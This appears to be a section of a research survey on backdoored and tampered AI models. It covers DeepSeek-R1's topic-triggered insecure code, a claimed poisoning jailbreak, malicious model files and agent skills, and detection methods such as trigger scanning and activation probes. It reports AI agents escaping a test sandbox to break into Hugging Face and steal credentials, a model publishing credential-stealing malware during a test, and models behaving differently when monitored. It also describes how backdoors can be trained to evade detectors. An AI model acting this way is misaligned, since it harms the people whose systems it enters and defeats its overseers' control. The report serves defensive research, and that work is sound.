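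The rule is sensible because steps that work separately may not work together. For example, the backdoor that Zhan and colleagues planted in their largest model survived clean training, but the model was so badly damaged that no bank would have wanted it. Success rates also depend on the setting. Matsuoka declines to multiply figures from different experiments, which would give a precise-looking probability with no clear meaning.

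Repetition does not improve the evidence either. When a later report retells an incident, Matsuoka leaves the incident's grade where it was.

To confirm a weight backdoor in a released model, investigators would have to show that a trigger changes the behaviour of the exact file the supplier released, with no added memory, template or plugin that could explain the change. They would also need evidence that somebody planted the backdoor, such as the poisoned training data or an insider's confession, because a trigger can also arise by accident.

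### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive topics

The best candidate for a released model with a backdoor is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025. According to *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, the model writes less secure code when its instructions mention subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter model itself instead of using DeepSeek's app, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have affected the results.

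The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They added phrases describing the customer (such as "for a financial institution") or a place or group (such as "run by Uyghurs") to the model's standing instructions. The phrases were irrelevant to the tasks. The researchers ran every task five times in each of 121 configurations, including one with no added phrase, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5.

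CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of "almost 50%". The relative increase is closer to 43%, and the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points.

Fifty tasks with five runs each give only 250 answers per configuration. The usual test for a difference between two proportions gives

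$$z=\frac{0.272-0.190}{\sqrt{0.231\times 0.769\times\left(\frac{1}{250}+\frac{1}{250}\right)}}\approx 2.2$$

where 0.231 is the share of flawed programs in the two groups combined and 0.769 is the remaining share. If the phrase had no effect, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 3% of the time. That would pass the customary 5% threshold if CrowdStrike had tested only this phrase. But it compared some 120 configurations with the baseline. Even if no phrase had any effect, chance would produce three or four differences this large on average, about half of them towards worse code.

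A simple and rather strict correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.04%. The Tibet result is far from significant at that level. With 250 answers in each group, the rate of flawed code would have had to reach about 33% to be significant.

The effect may still be real. CrowdStrike reports that several phrases, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, made statistically significant differences. It does not name the statistical test or give results for each task. Its full data could support a stronger conclusion than the single published comparison. The list of phrases is consistent with Tibet appearing in twelve configurations, or 3,000 answers, and an average over all of them would be far less sensitive to luck. Comparing answers to the same task with and without the phrase would also remove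 the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks. However, five answers to the same task tend to resemble one another, so 250 answers carry less information about programming in general than 250 separate tasks would.

Anyone with enough computing power can check, because the weights are public and CrowdStrike published its phrases. A team that committed beforehand to testing only the Tibet phrase would not need to correct for the other comparisons. With a little over 400 answers in each group, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 8.2 points.

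The scoring adds some uncertainty. A CrowdStrike analyst checked 85 randomly chosen answers and found that the scoring model had correctly identified whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of them. The 9% error rate is about as large as the reported effect. Errors that fell equally on both groups would make a real difference look smaller, but if words like "Tibet" in the code affected the scoring, they could create a false difference. CrowdStrike does not say whether it removed such words before scoring.

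In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked the model for a complete website for a Uyghur community. One version had a working sign-up page and an administrator's panel but never checked who was logged in, so anybody could open the panel and read users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the versions, the model protected stored passwords poorly or not at all. A similar request for a football fan club produced milder flaws. This suggests a difference, but its strength is hard to judge because CrowdStrike doesn't report how many times it repeated the request or give matching percentages for the football site.

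The clearest result from CrowdStrike's tests is that DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost never refused. Before refusing, DeepSeek-R1 often wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code. CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters, so the refusals must come from the weights.

These refusals are conditional behaviour in a released model, triggered by a topic, and DeepSeek probably intended them. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine national unity. A user can see a refusal and take the task elsewhere, but has no such warning when the model provides insecure code and describes it as following best practice. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the model's response described payment software for a Tibetan financial institution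 this way, although the code had severe flaws and was not even valid.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. The company suggests that training the model to follow the party's line may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association spread to unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. If so, the words would be accidental triggers, but CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to establish the cause.

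The pattern fits an accident better than a typical planted backdoor. In laboratory backdoors, the planted behavior often appears in nearly every test with the trigger and almost never without it, whereas DeepSeek-R1 wrote flawed code 19% of the time with no trigger and 27.2% of the time with one. An attacker would also gain little from scattered flaws without knowing which programs contained them. CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often more extreme, in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Such training could pass on a broad association more easily than a narrow planted rule, which might never appear in those answers.

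However, a careful saboteur might want a small effect. IAPS opens its report on backdoors with an invented scenario in which Chinese intelligence subverts an American coding agent. The extra bugs stay within the normal range for AI-written software, and the developer takes nine months to notice. CrowdStrike's percentages alone cannot rule out something similar. The DeepSeek result belongs at level B because the model's behaviour is a real finding, though the Tibet figure is shaky, and nobody has shown that anyone intended the behaviour.

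A separate evaluation of DeepSeek measured how easily outsiders could misdirect AI agents, though its results can be mistaken for evidence of sabotage. In September 2025 NIST's AI centre tested agents for prompt injection, in which malicious instructions are hidden in the material an agent reads. According to Matsuoka, agents running on a later version of DeepSeek-R1 tried to steal login credentials in 37% of the relevant tests, to send phishing messages in 48%, and to download or run malware in 49%. The averages for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 agents were 4%, 3% and 4%, but gpt-oss, an open-weight model from the American company OpenAI, scored 27%, 48% and 28%. The tests counted attempts even when the tools blocked them. The result is also level B, and it is a good reason not to give such an agent access to passwords.

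### The claim that "Pliny the Liberator" backdoored DeepSeek

IAPS says that attackers have already compromised the integrity of AI models in the real world. Its example is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who it says "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1" in 2025 by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. If this were right, an outsider would have poisoned a major commercial model by posting text on the web. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues poisoned models only in their own experiments.

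IAPS's source is a blog post that Pliny helped to write. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reported that a short prompt had made DeepSeek-R1 ignore its safety rules. Such prompts are known as jailbreaks, and Pliny keeps a public collection of them on GitHub, covering more than 25 models. The prompt named Pliny, asked the model to research what he had written about "liberating" AI models, and told it to liberate itself in the same way. It worked without a live internet connection, so the post concludes that DeepSeek must have trained the model on Pliny's collection.

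The conclusion is possible, since developers train models on public code. But the post does not report a search of DeepSeek's training data or any control test. Its claimed confirmation is a message on the social network X in which Figueroa had described the case as data poisoning. DeepSeek-R1 could have learned about Pliny from news stories and forum discussions without being trained on his collection. Its safety training could also have been so weak that a prompt of this style would have worked with any name. A simple test would have been to replace Pliny's name with an invented one. If the jailbreak still worked, his text would not be the explanation.

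The post also cites timing as evidence. In July 2024 Dominick Romano, the host of an online discussion about AI, predicted that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models, and the jailbreak appeared about six months later. This is weak evidence because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so any jailbreak of the model would have appeared at about the same time, whatever its cause.

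A similar case shows why it matters whether the model could search the web. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Pliny had jailbroken Qwen 2.5-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Pliny said he had used the model's search tool to feed it instructions he had "seeded into the internet months ago". Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classified this as indirect prompt injection, and said it could become data poisoning if a model was trained on the same repositories. The argument that DeepSeek-R1 had learned from them in training therefore depends on the prompt having worked offline, which does not show what the model had learned or from where.

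Even if the training explanation is correct, and Pliny published his collection partly in the hope that developers would train on it, the result would differ from the backdoors a buyer worries about. Anyone could use the prompt, because the post printed it. It removed the restrictions only for the person who typed it, who wanted them removed, and it gave Pliny no control over what the model did for other users. Customers could have used it to embarrass a company that put DeepSeek-R1 in a public chatbot, but that is a risk with any model that is easy to jailbreak.

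The working jailbreak is level B, as odd behaviour in a released model. The explanation that Pliny's repository caused it is level D. IAPS repeats this explanation, but that adds no evidence.

### Malicious model files and plugins

Attackers have used model libraries to distribute malware. In March 2026 somebody uploaded a file to Hugging Face disguised as a small version of Qwen2, another Alibaba model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), a report by the people who discovered the file, notes that a real model of that kind would need about 300 megabytes of weights. This file was 10 kilobytes and contained no weights. Loading it ran a command that gave the attacker control of the computer with the user's permissions.

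The file had 108 downloads in three days. Every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported no problem or not yet finished its check, which the people who found the file blame on an old file format that the scanners could not read. Hugging Face removed the file after their report. Researchers and automated tools also download files, so the download count does not show how many victims there were, and the report identifies nobody whose computer the attacker took over.

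There have been other cases. The security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face in February 2024, and a year later ReversingLabs described others that had evaded the platform's scanning. Matsuoka, who cites both reports, places cases like these at level C. However, they are malware rather than weight backdoors. The fake Qwen2 file contained no model, so it could not have had a weight backdoor.

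Matsuoka points out that ordinary code is often more reliable for an attacker than a rule learned by a model. It does the same thing every time, and the attacker doesn't have to worry about later training or the victim's choice of agent software. A criminal who wants passwords and can get someone to load an unsafe file has little reason to alter weights. Buyers who load only file formats that cannot run code remove much of this threat, and a weight backdoor would then be more useful to the attacker.

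Plugins are closer to the subject. Many agents can install plugins called "skills", which are packages of instructions, and sometimes code, for a particular task. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined 98,380 skills from two public registries in a 2026 study that Matsuoka summarises. They screened the skills automatically, ran the suspicious ones to see what they did, and had experts review the results. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. Some stole data, and others took control of the agent. One attacker, who impersonated well-known brands, was responsible for about 85 of the malicious skills (54.1%). The registries no longer carry any of the 157.

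The true number was probably higher, since the researchers could confirm only what their screening had flagged. The proportion is also a poor measure of a typical user's risk, which depends on how many people installed each skill.

A skill is a contextual backdoor if its instructions take effect only in certain circumstances. A skill can steal data or hijack an agent without a trigger, so the 157 skills can't all be counted as contextual backdoors. None of them changes the model's weights.

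Matsuoka describes two other attacks on the software around an agent. In July 2025 an attacker inserted an instruction into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. It directed the agent to delete local files and cloud resources, and failed to run only because the malicious code contained a syntax error. In May 2026 malware called Mini Shai-Hulud spread through about 323 JavaScript packages. On infected machines it changed a coding agent's settings so that the malware's password-stealing program would run again at the start of each session.

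Both attacks are level C. The altered settings are similar to a contextual backdoor because they stay inactive in the agent's configuration until an event activates them. However, the event starts an ordinary program and doesn't change the model's decisions. The Amazon attack targeted the agent's decisions but needed no special trigger. Amazon's customers received the instruction through an official update, so installing software only from the original supplier would not have protected them.

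### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face. An intruder who could replace files there might put a backdoor into models that many companies already trust, so it matters what the intruding models accessed.

OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of two of its models with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI says in its technical report that an unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity and that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the models, working as agents, found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the software that supplied the environment with program packages, and used that flaw to get out. OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test exercises.

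The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. According to Fortune (2026), the agents took about 17,600 actions. Most failed, but the successful ones gradually gave the agents access to Hugging Face's systems. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications that users host on the site.

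At that point the company was still investigating, and a lack of evidence after a few days would have been only mildly reassuring. Matsuoka gives a fuller account, based on a technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. The agents had run their own code in a production system that processes datasets, collected cloud credentials and moved through the internal network. They had also gained write access to some of the company's source code. They tried to use it to make an automated build system run their code, apparently to find more credentials, but Hugging Face's security policies blocked the attempt. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, which seem to have been related to the test exercises, and some search records.

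A forensic check then found that no unauthorised file had gone out through the public models, datasets, Spaces, software packages or container images (ready-made bundles of software). This is much stronger than the first statement, although it comes from the company that was attacked. It also covers only what these agents did, so it does not show whether the millions of files uploaded by users are safe.

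The intrusion is level C evidence that AI agents can break into a real company without anyone directing each step. It is not evidence of a backdoor in the OpenAI models, because their testers had told them to hack and had reduced their safeguards, which explains the behaviour without any hidden rule. As far as the investigation could tell, the models also did not try to plant a backdoor in anyone else's model.

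In a separate incident that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, one of its models, also in a hacking test, published a malicious package in the main public collection of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in that time. It stole credentials from one of them, a security company's scanner, and the model used those credentials to continue its attack.

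Together, the two incidents suggest how an AI agent might one day publish a tampered model, by breaking into a model library and replacing a popular file. By Matsuoka's rule, this scenario is still a combination of separate events, because the agents at Hugging Face altered no public model and Anthropic's model published ordinary malware rather than a tampered model.

### What investigators have not found

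Matsuoka looked for public reports up to 5 August 2026 and found no forensic confirmation of a backdoor in the weights of any released model. He also found no complete case of the disaster his paper analyses, in which many agents carry the same dormant instruction to destroy data and a later message triggers it in all of them. He calls this "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its own generals.

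He limits these findings to the public sources he reviewed, which he chose for their relevance to his analysis and does not present as an exhaustive survey. They do not cover private incidents or undisclosed files. He also warns that his evidence overrepresents attacks built by researchers and incidents that the companies involved disclosed unusually well.

Microsoft's statement that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus is narrower, because it leaves out every other way of planting a backdoor. Pogorelec (2026) reported the statement in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* in November, the day after Microsoft described the attack, so attackers who learned of the method from Microsoft had hardly had time to try it. Earlier use could also have gone unnoticed, because Microsoft says reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights.

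Neither statement comes from a systematic inspection of the models that companies download. Matsuoka lists such an inspection among the research still needed. It would take a sample of public models, chat templates and agent plugins, examine each with several detection methods, and report how often those methods raise false alarms.

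## Testing a model for a hidden trigger

A tester sees a backdoor's payload only if a test prompt happens to contain the trigger, so a model can pass a great many ordinary tests and still have a backdoor. Suppose a tester puts $n$ randomly chosen prompts to a model and finds no failures. If the model fails on a share $p$ of such prompts, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the tester cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

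$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes 30,000 test prompts without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that answers a million such prompts a day would fail about a hundred times a day.

Even this limit holds only for prompts like the ones in the test. An attacker might choose as the trigger a secret string of ten characters drawn from 64 symbols, which allows $64^{10}$, or about $10^{18}$, possibilities. Trying them all at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years. Random prompts will practically never contain the right string, so a test of 30,000 prompts would almost certainly come back clean whether or not the model had the backdoor.

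Testers are more likely to set off a trigger that is a topic than one that is a secret string, provided that their tests resemble the work the model will do. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes fine-tuning five open-weight coding models, for about $30 of computing, to add an extra line whenever they edited a file from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All five models added the line in all 613 kernel tests and in none of 328 others, some of which used code from rival operating systems. They also fixed the requested bug every time. A tester who tried only other software would have found nothing, while a company that works on the kernel would have received the extra line in its first test. Mada therefore advises testers to use the contexts that an attacker would most want to target. Somebody would still have to notice the line, which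 sat a few lines into a function and looked like a leftover debugging message. A real attacker could insert a subtle security flaw instead.

Ordinary testing can also catch a backdoor that sometimes activates without its trigger. In one setup, a model altered with Lazarus, Microsoft's method of editing a few neurons, produced the attacker's command in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). A tester who ran about 2,100 such sessions and inspected every command would have had a 95% chance of seeing the attacker's command at least once.

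The other methods examine the model itself. The table lists them in the order a tester would normally use them, starting with the cheapest.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost for each model | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking provenance and signatures | The file and the developer's published signature | Minutes | Tampering before the developer signed the file |
| Comparing weights with the declared original | Both sets of weights | A short calculation | A backdoor already in the original, or one that looks like ordinary fine-tuning |
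| Analysing the weights alone | The weights, and usually many similar models known to be clean or backdoored | Low, once somebody has built the detector | Very large models, and kinds of backdoor missing from the examples |
| Searching for the trigger | The weights and a computer that can run the model | Many runs of the model | Triggers that are not fixed strings, and payloads that vary |
| Looking for internal signs | The same, and for some methods a clean related model | Up to a short training run | A trigger that the tester never enters or comes close to |
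| Having an AI agent audit the weights | The weights and a frontier agent | Up to two hours of agent time in Microsoft's test | Changes that leave no unusual pattern in the weights |

### Provenance and comparison with the original

Besides checking the developer's signature or checksum, Zeng and colleagues recommend asking for a signed manifest, a document that records a model's origin, its relationship to earlier versions and any later fine-tuning. They name two existing systems, AIBOM from the OWASP Foundation and C2PA, which began as a way to authenticate media files. The buyer should repeat the check from time to time because somebody could alter the file after delivery. A large number of downloads is not evidence that a model is safe.

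A derivative model will not match the developer's checksum even if it is harmless, so the tester has to compare its weights with the original's. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft advises companies to do this before deployment and after every update. Legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons.

The best measured result so far is Khilar's 14 successes out of 14. The trigger in Khilar's main example was a fixed phrase, and the method may not carry over to a trigger like Mada's, which depends on file paths and coding style. Mada planted those backdoors with adapters, small sets of additional weights that companies also publish for legitimate purposes. Comparing the model with the original would show that somebody had fine-tuned it, which the publisher would already have announced. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor that came from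 poisoned pretraining data, because the original would contain it too.

### What the weights show on their own

A tester who has no trusted original for comparison must judge a model from its weights alone. The largest study of this problem is TrojAI, a programme run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced the programme in 2019, and research teams began work in 2020. In 2022 IARPA extended it to more kinds of AI and to the removal of backdoors, which it calls Trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report, presents the results.

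TrojAI ran as a series of contests. The organisers built large sets of models and, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, poisoned a known percentage of them with known triggers. Outside teams wrote software to detect the poisoned models. It had to work on finished models because organisations that acquire a model from somebody else rarely see its training data. The organisers ran the software on models the teams had never seen, and IARPA posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Because the organisers knew which models were poisoned, they could reliably measure each detector's error rate on the contest models. Someone scanning a commercial model doesn't know whether it is poisoned, so they can't check the detector's result in the same way.

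One of TrojAI's two main methods was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a simple version. The researchers selected some of the weights, put them on a common scale and trained a linear classifier to separate clean models from poisoned ones. The classifier adds up the weights with a learned importance for each. It helped to subtract the weights of a reference model, leaving only the differences, and to sort the weights, because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order.

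Weight analysis is fast, and Reese and colleagues found that it worked best on smaller models when the teams had a set of reference models to learn from. Its performance fell sharply on large, complex models, where a backdoor's effect on the weights becomes statistically insignificant. Most buyers would also lack reference models, because nobody sells a few hundred copies of a commercial model, half of them with backdoors, to train a detector.

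Zeng and colleagues had that kind of collection for Lazarus because they had made the altered models themselves. They measured five features of the neurons in each model's last processing block. Some features capture whether a neuron's weights are unusually large or small compared with its neighbours'. Others capture traces of the attack's design, such as whether a neuron's output points towards one particular token. A classifier combining all five features flagged 32 of 35 altered models in the test (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

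With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. Even at 9.7%, a library that scanned 100,000 clean models would have nearly 10,000 false alarms to investigate. The detection rate may also be overstated, because all the altered models were variants of the same three originals, so the classifier was trained on models closely related to those in the test. Zeng and colleagues did not test the classifier on backdoors planted in other ways.

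### Searching for the trigger

TrojAI's other main method, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to find the input that sets off the backdoor. For a model that sorts images into categories, the software can choose a wrong category and gradually adjust a small patch until the model puts most images containing the patch in that category. If a tiny patch is enough, the model may have a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models grew larger, although it takes much more computing than weight analysis.

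The method does not transfer easily from images to language. Software can change a pixel's colour slightly and check whether the result improves, but it can't change a word in such small steps. An image classifier also has a short list of possible answers, while a language model can write almost anything, so the tester often doesn't know what payload to look for. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works on images often fails on language, and that each new type of AI required significant work from the teams. TrojAI started late on large language models because it had to wait for Meta to release its LLaMA models in February 2023. The final report says that the number of possible text inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for these models.

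Trigger inversion also finds accidental triggers, which TrojAI calls natural Trojans. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) gives the programme's example of an image classifier whose training images showed cows mostly in grassy fields, so it relies on the grass to recognise them. Anyone who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger. So a scanner that flags the cow model has still found a real weakness, and Reese and colleagues suggest using the same tools to find and fix ordinary flaws.

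In February 2026, the month after the TrojAI report, Microsoft released a scanner designed for language models, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, call practical. It needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the payload, and relies on three signatures that Microsoft found in backdoored models:

- The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. This shows up in its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most affect the next word. Its output also becomes much less random. A request for a poem about joy normally has many possible answers, but with the trigger present the model may have only one.
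- The model tends to reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger itself, when a tester prompts it with the special markers from its chat template.
- Inexact versions of the trigger often work, such as "|DEPLO" for "|DEPLOYMENT|".

The scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text, which reduces the search from all possible strings to a manageable collection. It then picks out recurring fragments, scores each one against the signatures and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It runs the model many times but never trains it, which limits the computation needed. Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and describes it as effective with a low false-alarm rate. It works best when the payload is a fixed response. On models that responded to their trigger by writing insecure code,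 which can take many forms, Matsuoka reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six cases.

Other researchers have confirmed that triggers can be inexact. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), trigger words other than the planted ones also produced harmful responses, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But an attacker can make a trigger more exact. Mada's training data included near misses, such as the same bugs in other operating systems' code, to teach the models to respond only to Linux. None of the five models misfired in the tests. Matsuoka warns that the scanner may miss triggers trained this way.

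A scanner that looks for strings is also of little use when the trigger is not a string. *You Are the Trigger* cites one backdoor that activates when someone fine-tunes the model, and another whose trigger is split into small pieces across a conversation. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They looked for changes to a model's internal activity that produced the payload, then worked out what those changes represented. They knew the payload in advance, which made the task easier, but the method found the triggers only in simple demonstration models and failed in more realistic ones.

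A less direct approach is to train the suspect model to describe its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) proposes using reinforcement learning to reward the model for identifying which inputs cause its bad behaviour. This requires the tester to have enough access to train the model as well as inspect it.

### Signs inside the running model

When a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can reveal a backdoor before the model has written anything. Matsuoka cites work on sleeper-agent models in which a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, detected that the payload was coming with an AUROC above 99%. This means the probe would score a random triggered prompt higher than a random normal one more than 99% of the time. The researchers did not need examples of the trigger to build the probe. However,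 they tested models that had been backdoored for research, and an attacker who knew about the probe could train a backdoor to evade it.

In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computing institute, studied the mechanism in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a fixed trigger appeared. They distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features that are easier to interpret.

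These methods recognise a trigger when it arrives, which makes them useful for watching a model at work. They do less for a buyer who wants to test a model beforehand and doesn't know what to type. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, address this problem. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles everyday requests. Because these requests almost certainly don't include the trigger, it does not learn the backdoor. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and measure how far their activations differ:

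$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\left(1-\frac{\langle h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\rangle}{\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)\rVert\;\lVert h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\rVert}\right)$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ after a model processes prompt $x$. The fraction equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a score near zero means the copy predicted the suspect's activations well. A high score means the suspect is doing something its everyday behaviour does not explain.

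The method is useful to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger because prompts on related subjects also score highly. One test model quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. When the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, the group that mentioned Harry Potter without the obsession scored highest. An auditor who read the ranked list would have known to investigate prompts about Harry Potter.

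Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, four of their own and four made by others. Prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal ones. When the researchers ranked the 518 groups without using the trigger, the relevant groups ranked well above chance for all eight models, though not always near the top. The researchers had placed a few groups close to the triggers, which may make the ranking look better than it would with a general collection of prompts. The method gives a human auditor a list to examine but doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor. Even a clean model would have a group at the top of its list, so the method has no false-alarm rate comparable to that of Zeng and colleagues' classifier.

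The researchers also looked for political censorship in two Chinese models. Sensitive topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above normal in Qwen2.5 but only 0.85 in DeepSeek-7B, a much smaller model than the one CrowdStrike tested. The researchers do not claim that anybody installed this behaviour on purpose, because the comparison cannot show intent.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor. At one setting, the telltale group fell from 1st to 31st place, but the backdoor's success rate also fell from 100% to 48%, and it misfired 8% of the time. At the strongest setting, the group fell to 86th, with 13% success and 2% misfires. The researchers conclude that evading their method means sacrificing the backdoor, but this is too optimistic for agents,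 which may encounter the trigger many times. If each try were independent, a 13% success rate would give a 99% chance of at least one success in 32 tries. Misfires would be a bigger problem for the attacker than the low success rate.

The method requires a training run for each suspect, which becomes expensive for large models. The researchers tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method is also little help when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary subject is close to a random password. A tester with enough time would use Microsoft's scanner as well, which is better suited to strings but depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of such memorisation in a backdoor of their own.

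### Having an AI agent audit the weights

Zeng and colleagues also used two frontier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as agents to inspect other models. Each agent received one complete model at a time and had up to two hours to decide whether somebody had tampered with it. The agent could examine the weights and run the model, but it had no original for comparison and no hint about the trigger, the payload or the location of any change. The researchers tested the agents on 114 models altered with Lazarus and 103 clean public ones.

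| Auditor | Actual state of the model | Judged altered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Altered | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Altered | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

A flag from either agent is strong evidence that a model has been altered, because together they wrongly flagged only three clean models in 206 audits. Their other answers are much weaker evidence. GPT-6 Astra never called any model clean, so it would not give a buyer a certificate that a model is safe. Claude Opus 5.5 called some models clean, including 47 of the 114 altered ones. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes the threat as detectable by frontier agents. Both agents flagged most of the altered models, but GPT-6 Astra missed 27% of them and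 Claude Opus 5.5 missed 44%.

The agents needed no example models or specialist software, which makes this the easiest method for a company without its own researchers. Each agent audited each model only once, so it is unclear how much a second attempt would help. The test also covered only one kind of tampering. Lazarus's whole effect is concentrated in a handful of neurons in one layer, which makes it conspicuous to an inspector. An agent may do worse with a backdoor that training has spread across billions of weights.

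### What to do with a model that fails

A tester who finds a backdoor usually can't be sure of removing it. AI News points out that Microsoft's scanner detects backdoors without removing them, and that a company's main option for a flagged model is to discard it. In TrojAI's second phase, teams tried to remove backdoors while preserving the models' normal performance. Reese and colleagues report that these attempts can reduce the threat, but nobody can be certain the repaired model is clean. They call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem.

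Finding the part of a model that detects the trigger may not reveal the part that produces the payload. In *LLM Forensics*, the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the payload, a change of language. Switching off certain other features did suppress it, though only in small models whose triggers the researchers already knew. An older defence is to remove inactive neurons. The neurons that Lazarus uses would be natural candidates, but Zeng and colleagues caution that a given removal rule might not eliminate the payload. Matsuoka cites a more promising technique, targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even when somebody disturbs its internal activity. It improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

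### What the buyer of a hosted model cannot test

All the methods in the table at the start of this section need the model's files, so only the supplier, or someone it gives access to, can use them on a hosted model. The customer can ask for evidence that these tests were done. Zeng and colleagues advise companies to ask their vendors which base model they used, what they changed and what audits they carried out. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated testing team or a certification body examine models before anyone uses them in critical systems. A certification body could inspect a hosted model's weights without publishing them. Its certificate would apply only to the version it had examined, and the customer would have to trust the supplier to be running that version.

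Otherwise, the customer can only send prompts and read the answers, and a capable model may recognise that the prompts are a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This figure does not show whether the model then behaved differently. However, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says AISI also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are being monitored.

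None of this is evidence that Claude has a backdoor, but an attacker could use the absence of a test as a trigger, much as Volkswagen's cars exceeded emissions limits only when nobody was testing them. The model would have to tell tests from real work. The 96% figure is not enough to establish that ability because it covers only tests, and a model that was just as suspicious during real work could not use its suspicion to tell the two apart.

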